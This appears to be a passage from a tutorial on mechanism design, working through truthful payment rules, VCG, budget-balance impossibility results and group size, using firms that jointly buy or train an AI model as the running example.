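Cost sharing is a harder case because it usually involves several members with private information. Evans and Reiche report in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that Bester and Strausz found their own result fails with many agents. Evans and Reiche restore the result by allowing payments in advance, but only if a single agent has private information.

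### Lies that are impossible or costly

Sometimes the coordinator can rule out certain lies. Suppose members of a training project hold 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 usable examples, and the coordinator wants to give the model to those with at least 200,000. A member can add up to 100,000 fake examples without being caught, but the coordinator's checks would detect more than that.

If the coordinator asks for 200,000 examples, a member with 100,000 adds fakes and gets the model. If it asks for 300,000, that member can't reach the threshold, but a member with 200,000 can by adding fakes. The model then goes to exactly the right members, though one of them has to cheat to get it. No truthful rule can produce this allocation, because it would have to reward an honest submission of 200,000, and the smallest member would add fakes to match it.

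The proof fails here because the coordinator would have to count every submission of 200,000 as 300,000 to copy the equilibrium. The smallest member could then submit 200,000 and have it count as 300,000, which it could never have submitted itself.

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) shows when the principle still holds under such limits. Its *nested range condition* requires that if type a can pass for type b, and type b can pass for type c, then type a can also pass for type c. The example violates this condition because type 100,000 can pass for type 200,000, and type 200,000 for type 300,000, but type 100,000 cannot pass for type 300,000. Chen and colleagues' companies satisfy it because they can understate their data but not overstate them.

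A lie can also be possible but take effort. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) describes an insurer that wants to cover safe drivers and turn away risky ones. Insurance is worth 12 to a safe driver and 20 to a risky one. A good score on a driving test takes no effort for a safe driver and effort worth 15 for a risky one. A perfect score takes effort worth 10 for a safe driver and 30 for a risky one. If the insurer accepts good scores, risky drivers will make the effort to get one. If it requires a perfect score, only safe drivers will find it worthwhile, but they waste 10 on looking better than they are. The insurer can instead accept good scores and charge 6 for insurance. A safe driver then gives up only 6, while a risky driver would have to give up 21 for something worth 20.

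Without the revelation principle, finding a good mechanism can also take far more computation. In the standard setting, a computer can easily check whether any mechanism achieves a given goal, because it needs to consider only honest reports. When lies have costs, Kephart and Conitzer find that the problem is NP-complete in 11 of the 16 variants they consider, so no fast method is known for large cases. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves a similar result for finding the best mechanism when some lies are impossible, even with only two possible outcomes.

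### Too much to report

Each of the four firms can easily report its type because it is a single number. But suppose the developer offered 20 optional modules and the value of each depended on which others a firm had. There would be 2²⁰ possible packages, so a firm's full type would be a list of more than a million valuations. The firm would have to work them all out before reporting, although most would not affect the decision.

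*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the revelation principle doesn't guarantee a truthful mechanism that is simple or fast, or even one that a computer can run. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) was an early critique on these grounds. An indirect mechanism can require much less information. If the developer puts a fixed price on each module, a firm only has to say which ones it wants.

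## Which rules make the truth the best report?

A fixed price is the simplest truthful rule. Suppose a developer asks each of the four firms for its valuation and sells the model at 30 to every firm that reports at least 30. Firm 1, which values the model at 70, pays 30 whatever it reports, as long as it reports at least 30. If it reported less, it would lose a model worth more to it than the price. Firm 4, which values the model at 20, could get it by exaggerating, but would then pay 30. So neither firm can gain by misreporting.

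The price can also vary with the reports. Suppose the developer can support only two customers this year and chooses the firms with the two highest reports. Firms 1 and 2 get the model, and each pays 35, the highest report among the firms that don't get it. If Firm 3 had reported 45, Firms 1 and 2 would each have paid 45. Firm 3's report can therefore change what Firm 1 pays, but Firm 1's own report can't. Vickrey's auction is the same rule with a single winner.

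### Myerson's result

All truthful rules for yes-or-no decisions work this way. If the rule refuses a member at low reports and serves it at high ones while everyone else's reports stay fixed, the report at which the decision switches is the member's *critical value*. For Firms 1 and 2, it was 35.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, showed what truthful auctions have in common when bidders care about averages. The dominant-strategy version is simpler, and Nisan proves it in a textbook chapter for computer scientists. If refused members pay nothing, a rule is dominant-strategy truthful exactly when it meets two conditions:

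1. A member never loses access by reporting a higher valuation.
2. Each served member pays its critical value.

These conditions are enough to make the truth the best report. A member with valuation v and critical value c gains v − c if the rule serves it and nothing otherwise, so it wants to be served if v is above c and not if v is below c. An honest report gets the member the outcome it prefers in both cases, and no other report can lower the price.

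To see why the first condition is necessary, suppose a rule serves a firm that reports 50 but refuses it if it reports 60. The price at 50 can't be more than 50, or a firm with a valuation of 50 would report 60 to avoid paying. But then a firm with a valuation of 60 would report 50 and gain at least 10.

The second condition follows in two steps. First, all reports that get a firm served must lead to the same price, since otherwise the firm would choose the report with the lowest price. Second, that price must equal the critical value. Suppose the critical value is 35 but the price is 40. A firm with a valuation of 37 would get the model at a loss of 3 if it reported honestly, so it would do better to report 30 and not be served. If the price were 30, a firm with a valuation of 33 would be refused if it reported honestly, so it would report 36 and gain 3.

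Where truth-telling works, it works because a report decides whether a member gets the good but never what the member pays. Proportional shares fail because Firm 1 can get the same model at a lower price by reporting less. Equal shares fix each firm's price at 30, but this is the wrong level for Firm 1. The other firms' valuations add up to 105, so the group buys the model as soon as Firm 1 reports 15. If Firm 1 valued the model at 20 and reported honestly, it would pay 30 and lose 10.

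If a decision breaks the first condition, no payment rule can make the truth everyone's best report. For example, a coordinator might want to reserve a copy for the firm that values it least, perhaps to help small firms. Some firm would then gain by misreporting, whatever the coordinator charged.

A rule that meets both conditions can still make bad decisions. Suppose four firms value the model at 35, 35, 35 and 5, and the coordinator buys it for all of them if at least three report 30 or more. The critical value of Firms 1, 2 and 3 is then 30, while Firm 4 gets the model whatever it reports and pays nothing. Every firm has reason to be honest, but the group would pay 120 for a model worth 110 to them.

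A member that gets the good whatever it reports, as Firm 4 does here, has no critical value. The coordinator could charge Firm 4 a flat fee of 5 without giving it a reason to lie. But if Firm 4 valued the model at only 3, it would lose 2, so voluntary participation limits the fee to the lowest valuation Firm 4 might have.

### Paying for work

The same argument applies to costs, with the direction reversed. Suppose a training project needs two members to process one batch of data each. Three members could do it, at costs of 4, 6 and 9. The coordinator asks for their costs, picks the two lowest and pays each of those members 9, the lowest reported cost at which the coordinator would have turned them down.

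The member with a cost of 4 gains 5, and the one with a cost of 6 gains 3. Neither can raise its pay of 9 by claiming a higher cost, because the third member's report sets that pay. If the third member claimed a cost of 5 to get the job, it would be paid the critical value of 6 and lose 3.

The coordinator pays 18 for work that costs 10. Economists call the extra 8 an *information rent*, the surplus that a rule must leave to members so that they don't gain by overstating their costs. Paying members only the costs they report would not save the full 8, because the member with a cost of 6 would claim almost 9, and so would the member with a cost of 4 if it knew the others' costs.

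The coordinator can often choose how much work to assign, not just whether to assign any. Suppose it assigns two batches to a member that reports a unit cost of up to 5, one batch to a member that reports between 5 and 8, and none to a member that reports more than 8. Each batch has its own critical value, so the coordinator should pay 8 for the first batch and 5 for the second.

| True cost per batch | Gain from two batches (paid 13) | Gain from one batch (paid 8) | Gain from none |
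|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | −5 | −1 | 0 |

Each type does best with the amount that an honest report brings it.

If the amount of work varies smoothly, the sum over batches becomes an integral. Write x(A) for the work that the rule assigns to a member with unit cost A, given the others' reports, and Ā for the highest possible cost, at which the member does no work. The truthful payment to the member is

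$$t(A) = A\,x(A) + \int_A^{\bar A} x(z)\,dz$$

The first term covers the member's cost, and the integral is its information rent. For example, suppose unit costs lie between 0 and 10 and the rule assigns 10 − A units of work. A member that truthfully reports a unit cost of 4 does 6 units at a total cost of 24 and receives 42, so it gains 18. If it claims a cost of 5, it does 5 units for 37.5 and gains 17.5. If it claims a cost of 3, it also gains 17.5.

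Brown University's *Myerson’s Payment Characterization* (2025) derives the equivalent formula for valuations by comparing pairs of types. Translated into costs, the argument takes two unit costs, A and a higher one, B. Neither type may gain by imitating the other, which requires

$$A\,[x(A)-x(B)] \le t(A)-t(B) \le B\,[x(A)-x(B)]$$

Since B is larger than A, this is possible only if x(A) is at least as large as x(B), so a member with a lower cost must never do less work than one with a higher cost. As B approaches A, the two outer terms converge, which determines the pay for each extra bit of work. Adding up these amounts from Ā down to A gives the formula.

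Once the designer has chosen how much each member does at each report, the formula determines each member's payment, except for an amount that doesn't depend on that member's own report.

In Myerson's original version, members know only how likely the others are to have each value, and the formula applies to averages. In the first-price auction of the previous section, a bidder with a value of z wins with probability z. A bidder with a value of 0.8 therefore has an expected gain of 0.32, the area under the graph of this probability from 0 to 0.8. This matches the earlier calculation, and Vickrey's auction gives the bidder the same expected gain. Nisan calculates that both auctions raise one third on average. A seller who wants to raise more has to change who gets the object. Refusing to sell for less than one half raises the average to 5/12, but the seller sometimes keeps an object that a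 bidder wanted.

### Paying for the harm to others

Myerson's result describes every truthful rule for this kind of problem, including the inefficient ones. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule*, or VCG, is the truthful rule for a coordinator who wants the efficient decision. It takes its name from Vickrey's 1961 auction, Edward Clarke's 1971 work on public projects and Theodore Groves's 1973 general version.

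The coordinator asks for everyone's valuations and picks the decision with the highest total value minus cost. Each member then pays for the harm that its presence does to the others. This harm is how well off the others would have been under the best decision for them alone, minus how well off they are under the actual decision. Both calculations subtract the cost of the model from the others' total value.

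Write d for the decision, C(d) for its cost and vⱼ(d) for what member j reports that it is worth. Member i pays

$$p_i = h_i - \Bigl(\sum_{j \ne i} v_j(d) - C(d)\Bigr)$$

where hᵢ is the best result that the others could have had without it. The member's payoff is its own value minus this payment:

$$u_i = \Bigl(v_i(d) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(d) - C(d)\Bigr) - h_i$$

The member can't affect hᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports. The part in brackets is the group's total gain, counting this member at its true value and the others at their reported values. The coordinator maximises this total if the member is honest. A lie can change the decision but can't raise this total, so it can't make the member better off, even if the others are lying.

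The four firms are considering a model that costs 120. Without Firm 1, the other valuations total 105, so the other firms would not buy the model and would gain nothing. With Firm 1, the group buys it, and the others get something worth 105 to them for a cost of 120. Firm 1 therefore pays the shortfall of 15. Without Firm 2, the remaining valuations total 125 and the group would buy the model anyway, so Firm 2 does the others no harm and pays nothing. The same is true of Firms 3 and 4.

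| | Valuation | Total of the others | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 70 | 105 | 15 | 55 |
| Firm 2 | 50 | 125 | 0 | 50 |
| Firm 3 | 35 | 140 | 0 | 35 |
| Firm 4 | 20 | 155 | 0 | 20 |

Firm 1's payment of 15 is its critical value, the lowest report at which the group still buys. Reporting 15 was also Firm 1's best lie under proportional shares. Under VCG, Firm 1 gets that low price by reporting honestly, so it no longer needs to lie. If Firm 1 valued the model at only 10, the total would be 115 and the group would rightly not buy. Firm 1 could force the purchase by claiming 15, but it would pay 15 for something worth 10 to it.

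The payments add up to 15, and the model costs 120. The next section explains why this gap is so hard to close.

On the cost side, VCG again gives payments of 9. Without the member whose cost is 4, the other two would do the work at a total cost of 15. When that member takes part, their total cost is only 6, so the member is paid the 9 it saves them.

Truth remains the best report if the coordinator changes hᵢ, as long as member i can't influence it, or divides the cost differently before calculating the harm. In Apt's version, everybody first owes an equal share of the cost. For the four firms, that leaves net valuations of 40, 20, 5 and −10. No single firm changes the decision, so each pays 30. This covers the cost, but Firm 4 loses 10. Members may also have to pay for a project that doesn't go ahead. In one of Apt's examples, a bridge costs 30 and three people value it at 4, 3 and 22.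 The total is 29, so the bridge isn't built. The first person still pays 5 and the second 6, because each of them stopped a project that would have given the other two a combined net gain of that amount.

If a decision involves at least three options and members might value them in any way at all, the only truthful rules are VCG and variants of it that give extra weight to some members or options, or leave some options out. This is Roberts' theorem, which Nisan states. Yes-or-no decisions allow many other truthful rules, such as the rule of buying if three firms report at least 30.

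### Friends and false names

VCG protects the group against a firm that lies alone, but not against firms that cooperate. If Firm 2 reports 65 instead of 50, the valuations of Firms 2, 3 and 4 total 120. Firm 1 then does no harm and pays nothing. The lie also costs Firm 2 nothing, because the group would have bought the model anyway. Firm 1 could therefore offer Firm 2 up to 15 to lie.

A firm that can invent partners can avoid paying without another firm's help. Suppose Firm 1 registers a subsidiary that reports a valuation of 50. The reports now total 155 without Firm 1's and 175 without the subsidiary's, so both get the model free. Even a firm that values the model at 1 could register two fictitious firms that each report 120, and the group would buy the model without charging anyone.

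*On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) proves that VCG is not truthful when members can use false names, even if the group can exclude people from the good. This matters most for open networks where anyone can join under a pseudonym. False names should be easier to prevent among firms that have signed a contract with a coordinator who knows their identities.

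### Balancing the budget on average beliefs

A coordinator who settles for Bayesian truthfulness can make the efficient decision and have the payments match the cost exactly. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and incomplete information*, showed how to do this when members' beliefs about each other meet a compatibility condition. The condition holds, for example, if each member's beliefs about the others' types don't depend on its own type.

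Under VCG, a member pays for the harm it actually does to the others, while under the expected-externality rule it pays for the harm it can be expected to do, given its own report and the others' likely types. That expected harm doesn't depend on what the others report, so the coordinator can give them the money without affecting their incentives.

Write Eᵢ(rᵢ) for the total gain that the others can expect if member i reports rᵢ and they are honest. On top of its share of the cost, each of the n members receives

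$$E_i(r_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} E_j(r_j)$$

The first term makes the member care about the others' expected gain as much as its own. The second term is the member's contribution to the other members' rewards. These amounts add up to zero across the whole group.

Suppose two firms are considering buying a model that costs 90. Each values it at either 20 or 80, with equal probability, and they split the cost equally before any adjustment. They should buy it unless both value it at 20.

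If a firm reports 80, the purchase is certain. The other firm then gains 35 or loses 25, for an expected gain of 5. If the firm reports 20, the two firms buy only if the other firm's valuation is 80, so the other firm's expected gain is 17.5. Reporting 80 therefore costs a firm 12.5 more than reporting 20, and the other firm receives that money.

| Reports | Decision | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | Buy | 45 and 45 |
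| 80 and 20 | Buy | 57.5 and 32.5 |
| 20 and 20 | Don't buy | 0 and 0 |

The payments cover the cost exactly in every case. A firm with a valuation of 80 expects to gain 28.75 if it is honest and 23.75 if it reports 20. But a firm with a valuation of 20 expects to lose 6.25 even if it tells the truth, which is its best report. Half the time it pays 32.5 for a model worth 20 to it. It would refuse to take part if it could make that choice after learning its valuation.

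The rule also depends on the coordinator knowing the firms' beliefs. Suppose the coordinator sets these payments assuming even odds, but a firm with a valuation of 80 thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its partner's is also 80. The firm would then expect to gain 32.5 on average by reporting truthfully and 38 by reporting 20. If both firms have this valuation and this belief, both report 20, and they don't buy a model that would have left them 70 better off together.

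Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, describe a series of papers showing that, in many settings with independent types, every Bayesian truthful rule has a dominant-strategy counterpart with the same expected payoffs. For the two firms, one such counterpart charges each firm its VCG payment, plus 22.5 if its partner reports 80. It collects 102.5 if only one valuation is 80 and 65 if both are. That is 12.5 too much half the time and 25 too little a quarter of the time, so the budget balances on average. The advantage of the Bayesian rule is that its budget balances every time, which a group with a reserve fund might not need.

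Stronger Bayesian rules are possible when valuations are correlated, so that a firm's own valuation helps predict its partner's. The coordinator can then require each firm to bet on the other's report, at odds that are fair only if the firm reported its own valuation honestly. Yang and Yang consider such rules fragile and look instead for rules under which honesty remains best once the reports are known.

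### When valuation and cost are both private

In joint training, a member's type consists of its valuation of model quality, θ, and its unit training cost, A. VCG still works because its proof doesn't require the type to be a single number. The coordinator asks for both numbers, picks the efficient division of work and calculates each member's effect on the others. Myerson's conditions do require a single number, because with two it is no longer obvious which of two reports is higher.

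Sometimes the two numbers reduce to one. In the payoff used by Huang and colleagues, a member that processes b examples out of a total of B gets θ ln(1 + √B) − Ab. If the group uses no money, dividing by A doesn't change which outcome the member prefers:

$$\frac{U}{A} = \frac{\theta}{A}\ln\left(1+\sqrt{B}\right) - b$$

A member's ranking of the combinations of quality and work depends only on the ratio θ/A. A member with θ = 50 and A = 0.1 has the same ranking as a member with θ = 100 and A = 0.2. Even if the coordinator asks for both numbers, these two members will make the same choice unless they are indifferent between options. The coordinator may as well ask only for the ratio and treat the problem as one-dimensional. Members with a higher ratio are willing to do more work for the same model.

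They differ again once payments are allowed. If the coordinator offers a member 15 to take over 100 examples from someone else, a member with a unit cost of 0.1 gains 5 and one with a unit cost of 0.2 loses 5. The rule then has to deal with two dimensions.

The natural replacement for Myerson's first condition is *weak monotonicity*. If a member's new report changes the outcome from one option to another, its reported value for the new option must not have fallen relative to its reported value for the old one. Every truthful rule satisfies this. Nisan, who assumes a fixed list of options, cites a proof that with suitable payments, weak monotonicity is also enough to make a rule truthful if the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible.

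But comparing two types at a time isn't always enough. Suppose a member can be one of three types, and the coordinator offers three packages: a small model of quality 1 for one unit of work, a medium one of quality 2 for three units, and a large one of quality 4 for no work. Each package is worth θ times quality minus A times work. The coordinator wants each type to take the package in bold.

| Type | Small | Medium | Large |
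|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, A = 1 | **0** | −1 | 4 |
| θ = 2, A = 1 | 1 | **1** | 8 |
| θ = 1, A = 2 | −1 | −4 | **4** |

For any two of these types, the coordinator can find prices that make both choose as intended, but no prices work for all three. To keep the second type from switching to the large model, that model must cost at least 7 more than the medium one. To keep the first type from switching to the medium model, that model can be at most 1 cheaper than the small one. The large model must therefore cost at least 6 more than the small one, but the third type will switch to the small model if the difference is more than 5.

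*Cyclic monotonicity*, which Yang and Yang credit to Jean-Charles Rochet (1987), rules out such conflicts. It requires that when any number of types are arranged in a loop and each takes the next one's package instead of its own, the total value before payments does not rise. In the example, it rises from 5 to 6. Payments can't help, because the same three prices appear in both totals and cancel out. If no loop raises the total, there are payments that make the truth the best report. A coordinator with many possible types and packages has many loops to check, which is one reason to look for rules that depend only on a ratio.

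### Members who don't know their own valuation

A firm can seldom be sure what a model will be worth before using it, but it can report the expected value. Suppose Firm 1 thinks the model is equally likely to be worth 50 or 90 to it. If it cares only about its average gain, it should report 70, because its report still can't affect its price.

Reporting its first estimate is no longer always best for Firm 1 if the other firms know something relevant. Myerson distinguishes uncertainty about a bidder's tastes from uncertainty about the quality of the object, such as whether a painting is an old master or a copy. If the other firms have tested an early version of the model and report low valuations, Firm 1 should probably lower its own estimate. Their low reports also raise the price Firm 1 pays under VCG, since its critical value is 120 minus their total. If it keeps its first estimate, it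 will tend to pay a high price for a poor model.

In federated learning, members may be unsure of their valuations because their data are only a sample. A hospital, for example, wants a model that works well for its future patients but has data only from a sample of past ones. Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021) studied such members in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* and found that those with unusual data and relatively many examples have the strongest incentive to leave or to tamper with the training. A hospital in that position could, for instance, exaggerate its updates to pull the shared model towards its own patients.

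Their remedy is an approximation of VCG. Each member pays according to how much its presence worsens the model's performance on the other members' training data. Calculating this exactly would mean training the model once with everybody and once without each member, so a group of 100 hospitals would need 101 training runs. Zhang and colleagues compute the payments incrementally, in a time that grows with the logarithm of the number of members, so going from 100 members to 10,000 would roughly double it. A second version sorts members into clusters and adds noise to protect their privacy. The designer can trade privacy against the number of training rounds and the accuracy of the payments.

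Because the members have only samples, the guarantees are approximate. With high probability, a member can gain only a little by departing from the prescribed algorithm, and the error shrinks as the amount of data grows. The proofs cover fairly simple models, such as ridge regression and regularised logistic regression, whose training problem has a single best solution, unlike that of large neural networks.

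Zhang and colleagues also leave out the cost of training, so a member in their model has no reason to avoid work. Most earlier researchers who studied incentives in federated learning focused on that cost. They looked for ways to compensate members and get them to report their costs truthfully, but assumed that members would then follow the training algorithm. Later work also covers private costs, including Wang and colleagues' study of firms that pool their GPUs.

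## Why can a truthful rule not also be efficient, voluntary and self-financing?

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule gets honest reports and the right decision from the four firms, but it raises only 15 towards a model that costs 120, so somebody else has to pay the other 105. If the model costs 100, any three of the firms together value it at 105 or more, so the group would buy it even without the fourth. No firm then owes anything, and somebody else has to pay the whole 100.

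### Every firm gets the whole gain as a discount

Write S for the sum of the valuations and C for the cost, so that the group gains S − C from the purchase. Each firm's VCG payment is its valuation minus that gain, or zero if the gain is larger:

$$p_i = \max\bigl(0,\; v_i-(S-C)\bigr)$$

If the purchase costs 120, it creates a gain of 55, so only Firm 1 pays anything. The firms' net gains are 55, 50, 35 and 20, which add up to 160. This total exceeds the gain from the purchase by 105, which is the deficit.

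The amount the firms keep is their information rent. Firm 2 has to keep its 50 because the group should buy the model even if Firm 2 has no use for it, so an efficient rule gives Firm 2 the model whatever it reports. If the rule charged more for a report of 50 than for a report of 0, Firm 2 would report 0.

The rule raises less money when the group gains more from the purchase. If the model cost 170, the group would gain only 5, and the firms would pay 65, 45, 30 and 15, or 155 in total. The payments cover the cost only if the model is worth exactly what it costs.

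Other payment rules can't do much better. Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that if a rule always makes the efficient decision and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, it must charge each member the VCG payment plus an amount that doesn't depend on that member's own report. Holmström extended the result in 1979 to narrower sets of possible valuations. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) starts from this result, which holds whenever a valuation can lie anywhere within some range.

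Voluntary participation limits the extra amount, as it limited the flat fee in the previous section. If Firm 2's valuation could be zero, the coordinator can't add anything to its bill. If the coordinator knew that every firm valued the model at 10 or more, it could charge Firms 2, 3 and 4 a flat 10 each and raise 45 altogether. The problem disappears only when the coordinator knows enough not to need the reports. If it were certain that each firm valued the model at 30 or more, it could charge everyone 30.

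### A buyer and a seller

The conflict can remain even if a coordinator settles for weaker guarantees, accepting Bayesian truthfulness and asking only that participation be *voluntary on average*, meaning that no member expects to lose once it knows its own type but not the others'. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller and one buyer whose valuations of an object are independent. If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value within them is possible, any Bayesian truthful rule that makes all the worthwhile trades either needs outside money or leaves a trader expecting to lose.

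Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under an efficient rule, a buyer with a value of v trades with probability v, so by Myerson's formula its information rent is v²/2, which averages one sixth. The seller's rent also averages one sixth. But the trades themselves create an average gain of only one sixth, so the rents exceed the gain by one sixth. In general, the smallest average subsidy is

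$$\int \bigl(1-F(p)\bigr)\,G(p)\,dp$$

where 1 − F(p) is the chance that the buyer values the object at more than p, and G(p) is the chance that the seller values it at less than p.

Without a subsidy, the traders have to give up some worthwhile trades. Suppose they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least k. The average gain from trade is then

$$\frac16-\frac{k^2}{2}+\frac{k^3}{3}$$

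and the rents add up to (1 − k)³/3. A small k sacrifices only trades that were worth very little, so the gain hardly falls, but the rents fall quickly. The two are equal at k = ¼, where both are 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this is the best that any self-financing and voluntary procedure can do. The traders make only 56 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the most valuable ones, and they bring 84 per cent of the possible gain. If a profit-seeking broker runs the exchange, it requires a difference of at least one half, which cuts the gain to half of what is possible.

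The condition that every value be possible matters. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, they can trade at a price of 2 whenever both agree. This rule is truthful, voluntary and efficient, and needs no subsidy. But according to Myerson and Satterthwaite, no rule can have all four properties if there is even a small chance of the values in between.

### The same problem in a joint purchase

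Two firms that share the cost of a model face the same problem as a buyer and a seller. Suppose the model costs 100 and each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A second firm with a valuation of 70 will join if the first pays at least 30, much as a seller with a cost of 30 will sell for any price above 30. So an efficient rule needs an average subsidy of 16.7, and the best self-financing rule buys the model only if the two valuations add up to at least 125.

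A provision threshold can achieve this. Each firm writes down an offer. If the offers total at least 100, the firms buy the model and split any excess equally. In one equilibrium, each firm offers two thirds of its valuation plus 8.3. Two firms with valuations of 60 then offer 48.3 each, or 96.7 in total, so they don't buy the model, even though buying it would have left them 20 better off in total. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied the equivalent haggling game between a buyer and a seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy yields a higher average gain than this equilibrium.

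### How much outside money?

A sponsor could pay for efficiency instead. The average subsidy is fixed at 16.7, but the largest subsidy depends on the rule. Under VCG, two firms that both value the model at 100 pay nothing, and the sponsor pays the full 100. A sponsor with a limited budget may care more about this case than about the average.

Le and colleagues found the rule with the lowest possible ceiling on the subsidy. In the two-firm example, each firm pays its VCG payment plus the amount, if any, by which its partner's valuation exceeds 50, minus 12.5. This adjustment doesn't depend on the firm's own report, so honesty is still best. The adjustment averages zero, which leaves the average subsidy at 16.7, but the sponsor never pays more than 25. If both firms value the model at 100, each now pays 37.5.

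Participation is now voluntary only on average. Suppose one firm values the model at 90 and the other at 5. The total is below 100, so they don't buy it, but the second firm still pays 27.5 because the first firm's valuation is so high. The sponsor may also have to pay when the firms don't buy the model. If both valuations are 40, it pays each firm 12.5.

A version of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's rule makes the subsidy exactly 16.7 every time, but it is only Bayesian truthful.

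The firms can also do without a sponsor if they sign a binding contract before they learn their valuations. Each could pay a joining fee of 12.5, and the two fees would cover the highest subsidy of 25. A firm's information rent averages 16.7, so it expects to gain 4.2 when it signs. But a firm that then learns its valuation is below 50 expects to lose, so the contract must bind the half of all firms that would rather leave. Le and colleagues prove that a buyer and a seller can trade in this way without ever needing a subsidy if, and only if, twice their average gain is at least as large as the lowest ceiling. Here twice the average gain is 33.3, well above the required 25.

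| Rule for the two firms | Average subsidy | Largest subsidy | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 16.7 | 100 | Independence from outside money |
| VCG with the adjustment | 16.7 | 25 | The same, and a guarantee against paying for nothing |
| Expected-externality rule with a fixed subsidy | 16.7 | 16.7 | The same, and truthfulness whatever the firms believe |
| Adjustment plus a joining fee of 12.5 | None | None | The freedom to leave after learning one's valuation |
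| Buy only if the valuations total 125 | None | None | 16 per cent of the possible gain |

### Why large groups do worse

Adding traders makes the problem milder for ordinary goods. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average subsidy for the whole market approaches one quarter as the market grows, so the subsidy per trade shrinks towards zero. For a common good that nobody can be kept from using, adding members can make the problem much worse.

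Suppose that each member of a group values a model at either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and that the model costs 25 per member. The average valuation is twice the cost per member, so a large group should almost always buy.

| Members | Cost | Chance that the purchase is worthwhile | Chance that the best voluntary, self-financing rule buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 250 | 95% | 49% |
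| 100 | 2,500 | Almost 100% | 1.6% |

(These figures require voluntary participation and a balanced budget only on average. Stricter versions would make the last column no higher.)

Suppose the group of 100 buys the model if at least 50 members report a valuation of 100. A member with that valuation could report 0 instead. This changes the decision only if exactly 49 of the other 99 members report 100, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. Lying would therefore lose the member an 8 per cent chance of something worth 100 to it, so the coordinator can charge it at most 8 on average for telling the truth. Only half the members have the high valuation, so the group collects at most 4 per member. It needs 13.5 per member, because it buys 54 per cent of the time at a cost of 25 per member.

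The coordinator can require more high reports before it buys. Each report is then more likely to be decisive when the group buys, so members will pay more towards each purchase. But the payments cover the cost only if the coordinator requires at least 61 high reports, and the group hardly ever gets that many.

This is the large-group result mentioned earlier. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proved it under very mild conditions, provided that members' types are independent. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives the same explanation, that most members can claim a valuation of zero without noticeably changing the chance of a purchase.

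The result depends on the cost growing with the group. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that the most a group can collect grows only with the square root of its size. In the example, 100 members can raise about 400, and 10,000 members about 4,000. If the cost grows faster than the square root, the chance of a purchase falls to zero as the group grows. If it grows more slowly, a voluntary and truthful rule can come as close to efficiency as desired in a large enough group and still cover its costs on average.

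Xi and Xie's rule buys the good if the reported valuations add up to more than their expected total minus an allowance that grows slightly faster than the square root of the group's size. A large group therefore almost always buys, but each member keeps just enough influence that the coordinator can charge for it. The coordinator needs to know only the average valuation.

For a jointly trained model, it therefore matters what the members are paying for. The cost of a single training run may not depend on how many firms use the model, but the total cost of connecting firms' systems grows with every new member. The group can also withhold the model from those who don't pay, which changes the large-group result because each member's report then has more influence over whether that member gets the model.

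Mailath and Postlewaite's result assumes known probabilities, but a designer who doesn't trust any probabilities may fare no better. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studies a cautious designer who judges a rule first by its worst outcome, then by its second-worst, and so on. When selling ordinary goods, such a designer chooses an efficient rule. But when a profit-seeking firm designs a rule for a public good this way, a large group has a real chance of getting the good only if nearly everyone has a high valuation. Under the efficient rule, the firm can collect little from high-valuation members because none of them is decisive. It therefore cuts back provision when there are fewer of them, to make understating riskier.

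### Betting on a partner's report

When valuations are correlated, the bets mentioned in the previous section can make a rule truthful and efficient without compulsion or a subsidy on average. Suppose two firms each value a model at 0 or 100, and each thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has the same valuation. The model costs 90, so they should buy it if at least one of them values it at 100. The coordinator splits the cost equally among the firms that report 100.

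If a firm with a valuation of 100 reports honestly, it pays 45 two thirds of the time and 90 otherwise, for an expected gain of 40. If it reports 0, it gets the model free whenever its partner reports 100. This raises its expected gain to 66.7, so the firm lies.

The coordinator can prevent this by making every firm that reports 0 take a bet. The firm wins 30 if its partner also reports 0 and loses 60 if its partner reports 100. The bet is fair for a firm whose valuation really is 0. A lying firm expects that its partner will probably report 100, so it expects to lose 30 on average. Its expected gain from lying falls to 36.7, less than it would get by reporting honestly. The group now makes every worthwhile purchase and balances its budget on average.

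These bets wouldn't work if the firms' valuations were independent, because a firm that lied would then have the same beliefs about its partner as an honest one. They also require firms that don't mind risk and can pay when they lose. For example, a firm with no use for the model has to pay 60 whenever its partner wants the model. Neeman recounts earlier work showing that risk aversion, limited funds and collusion can each make such bets fail.

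Neeman objects that a firm's beliefs may not reveal its valuation. Suppose some firms have no use for the model but know their industry well enough to expect their partner to want it. Such a firm would expect to lose 30 by reporting honestly and so refuse to take part. If the coordinator made the bet fair for this firm, it would also be fair for a firm with the same beliefs that wanted the model and lied about it. Neeman proves that when every belief is compatible with different valuations, members keep some information rent however strongly their types are correlated. The chance of providing the good then falls towards zero as the group grows, as it does with independent types.

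### Paying for somebody else's work

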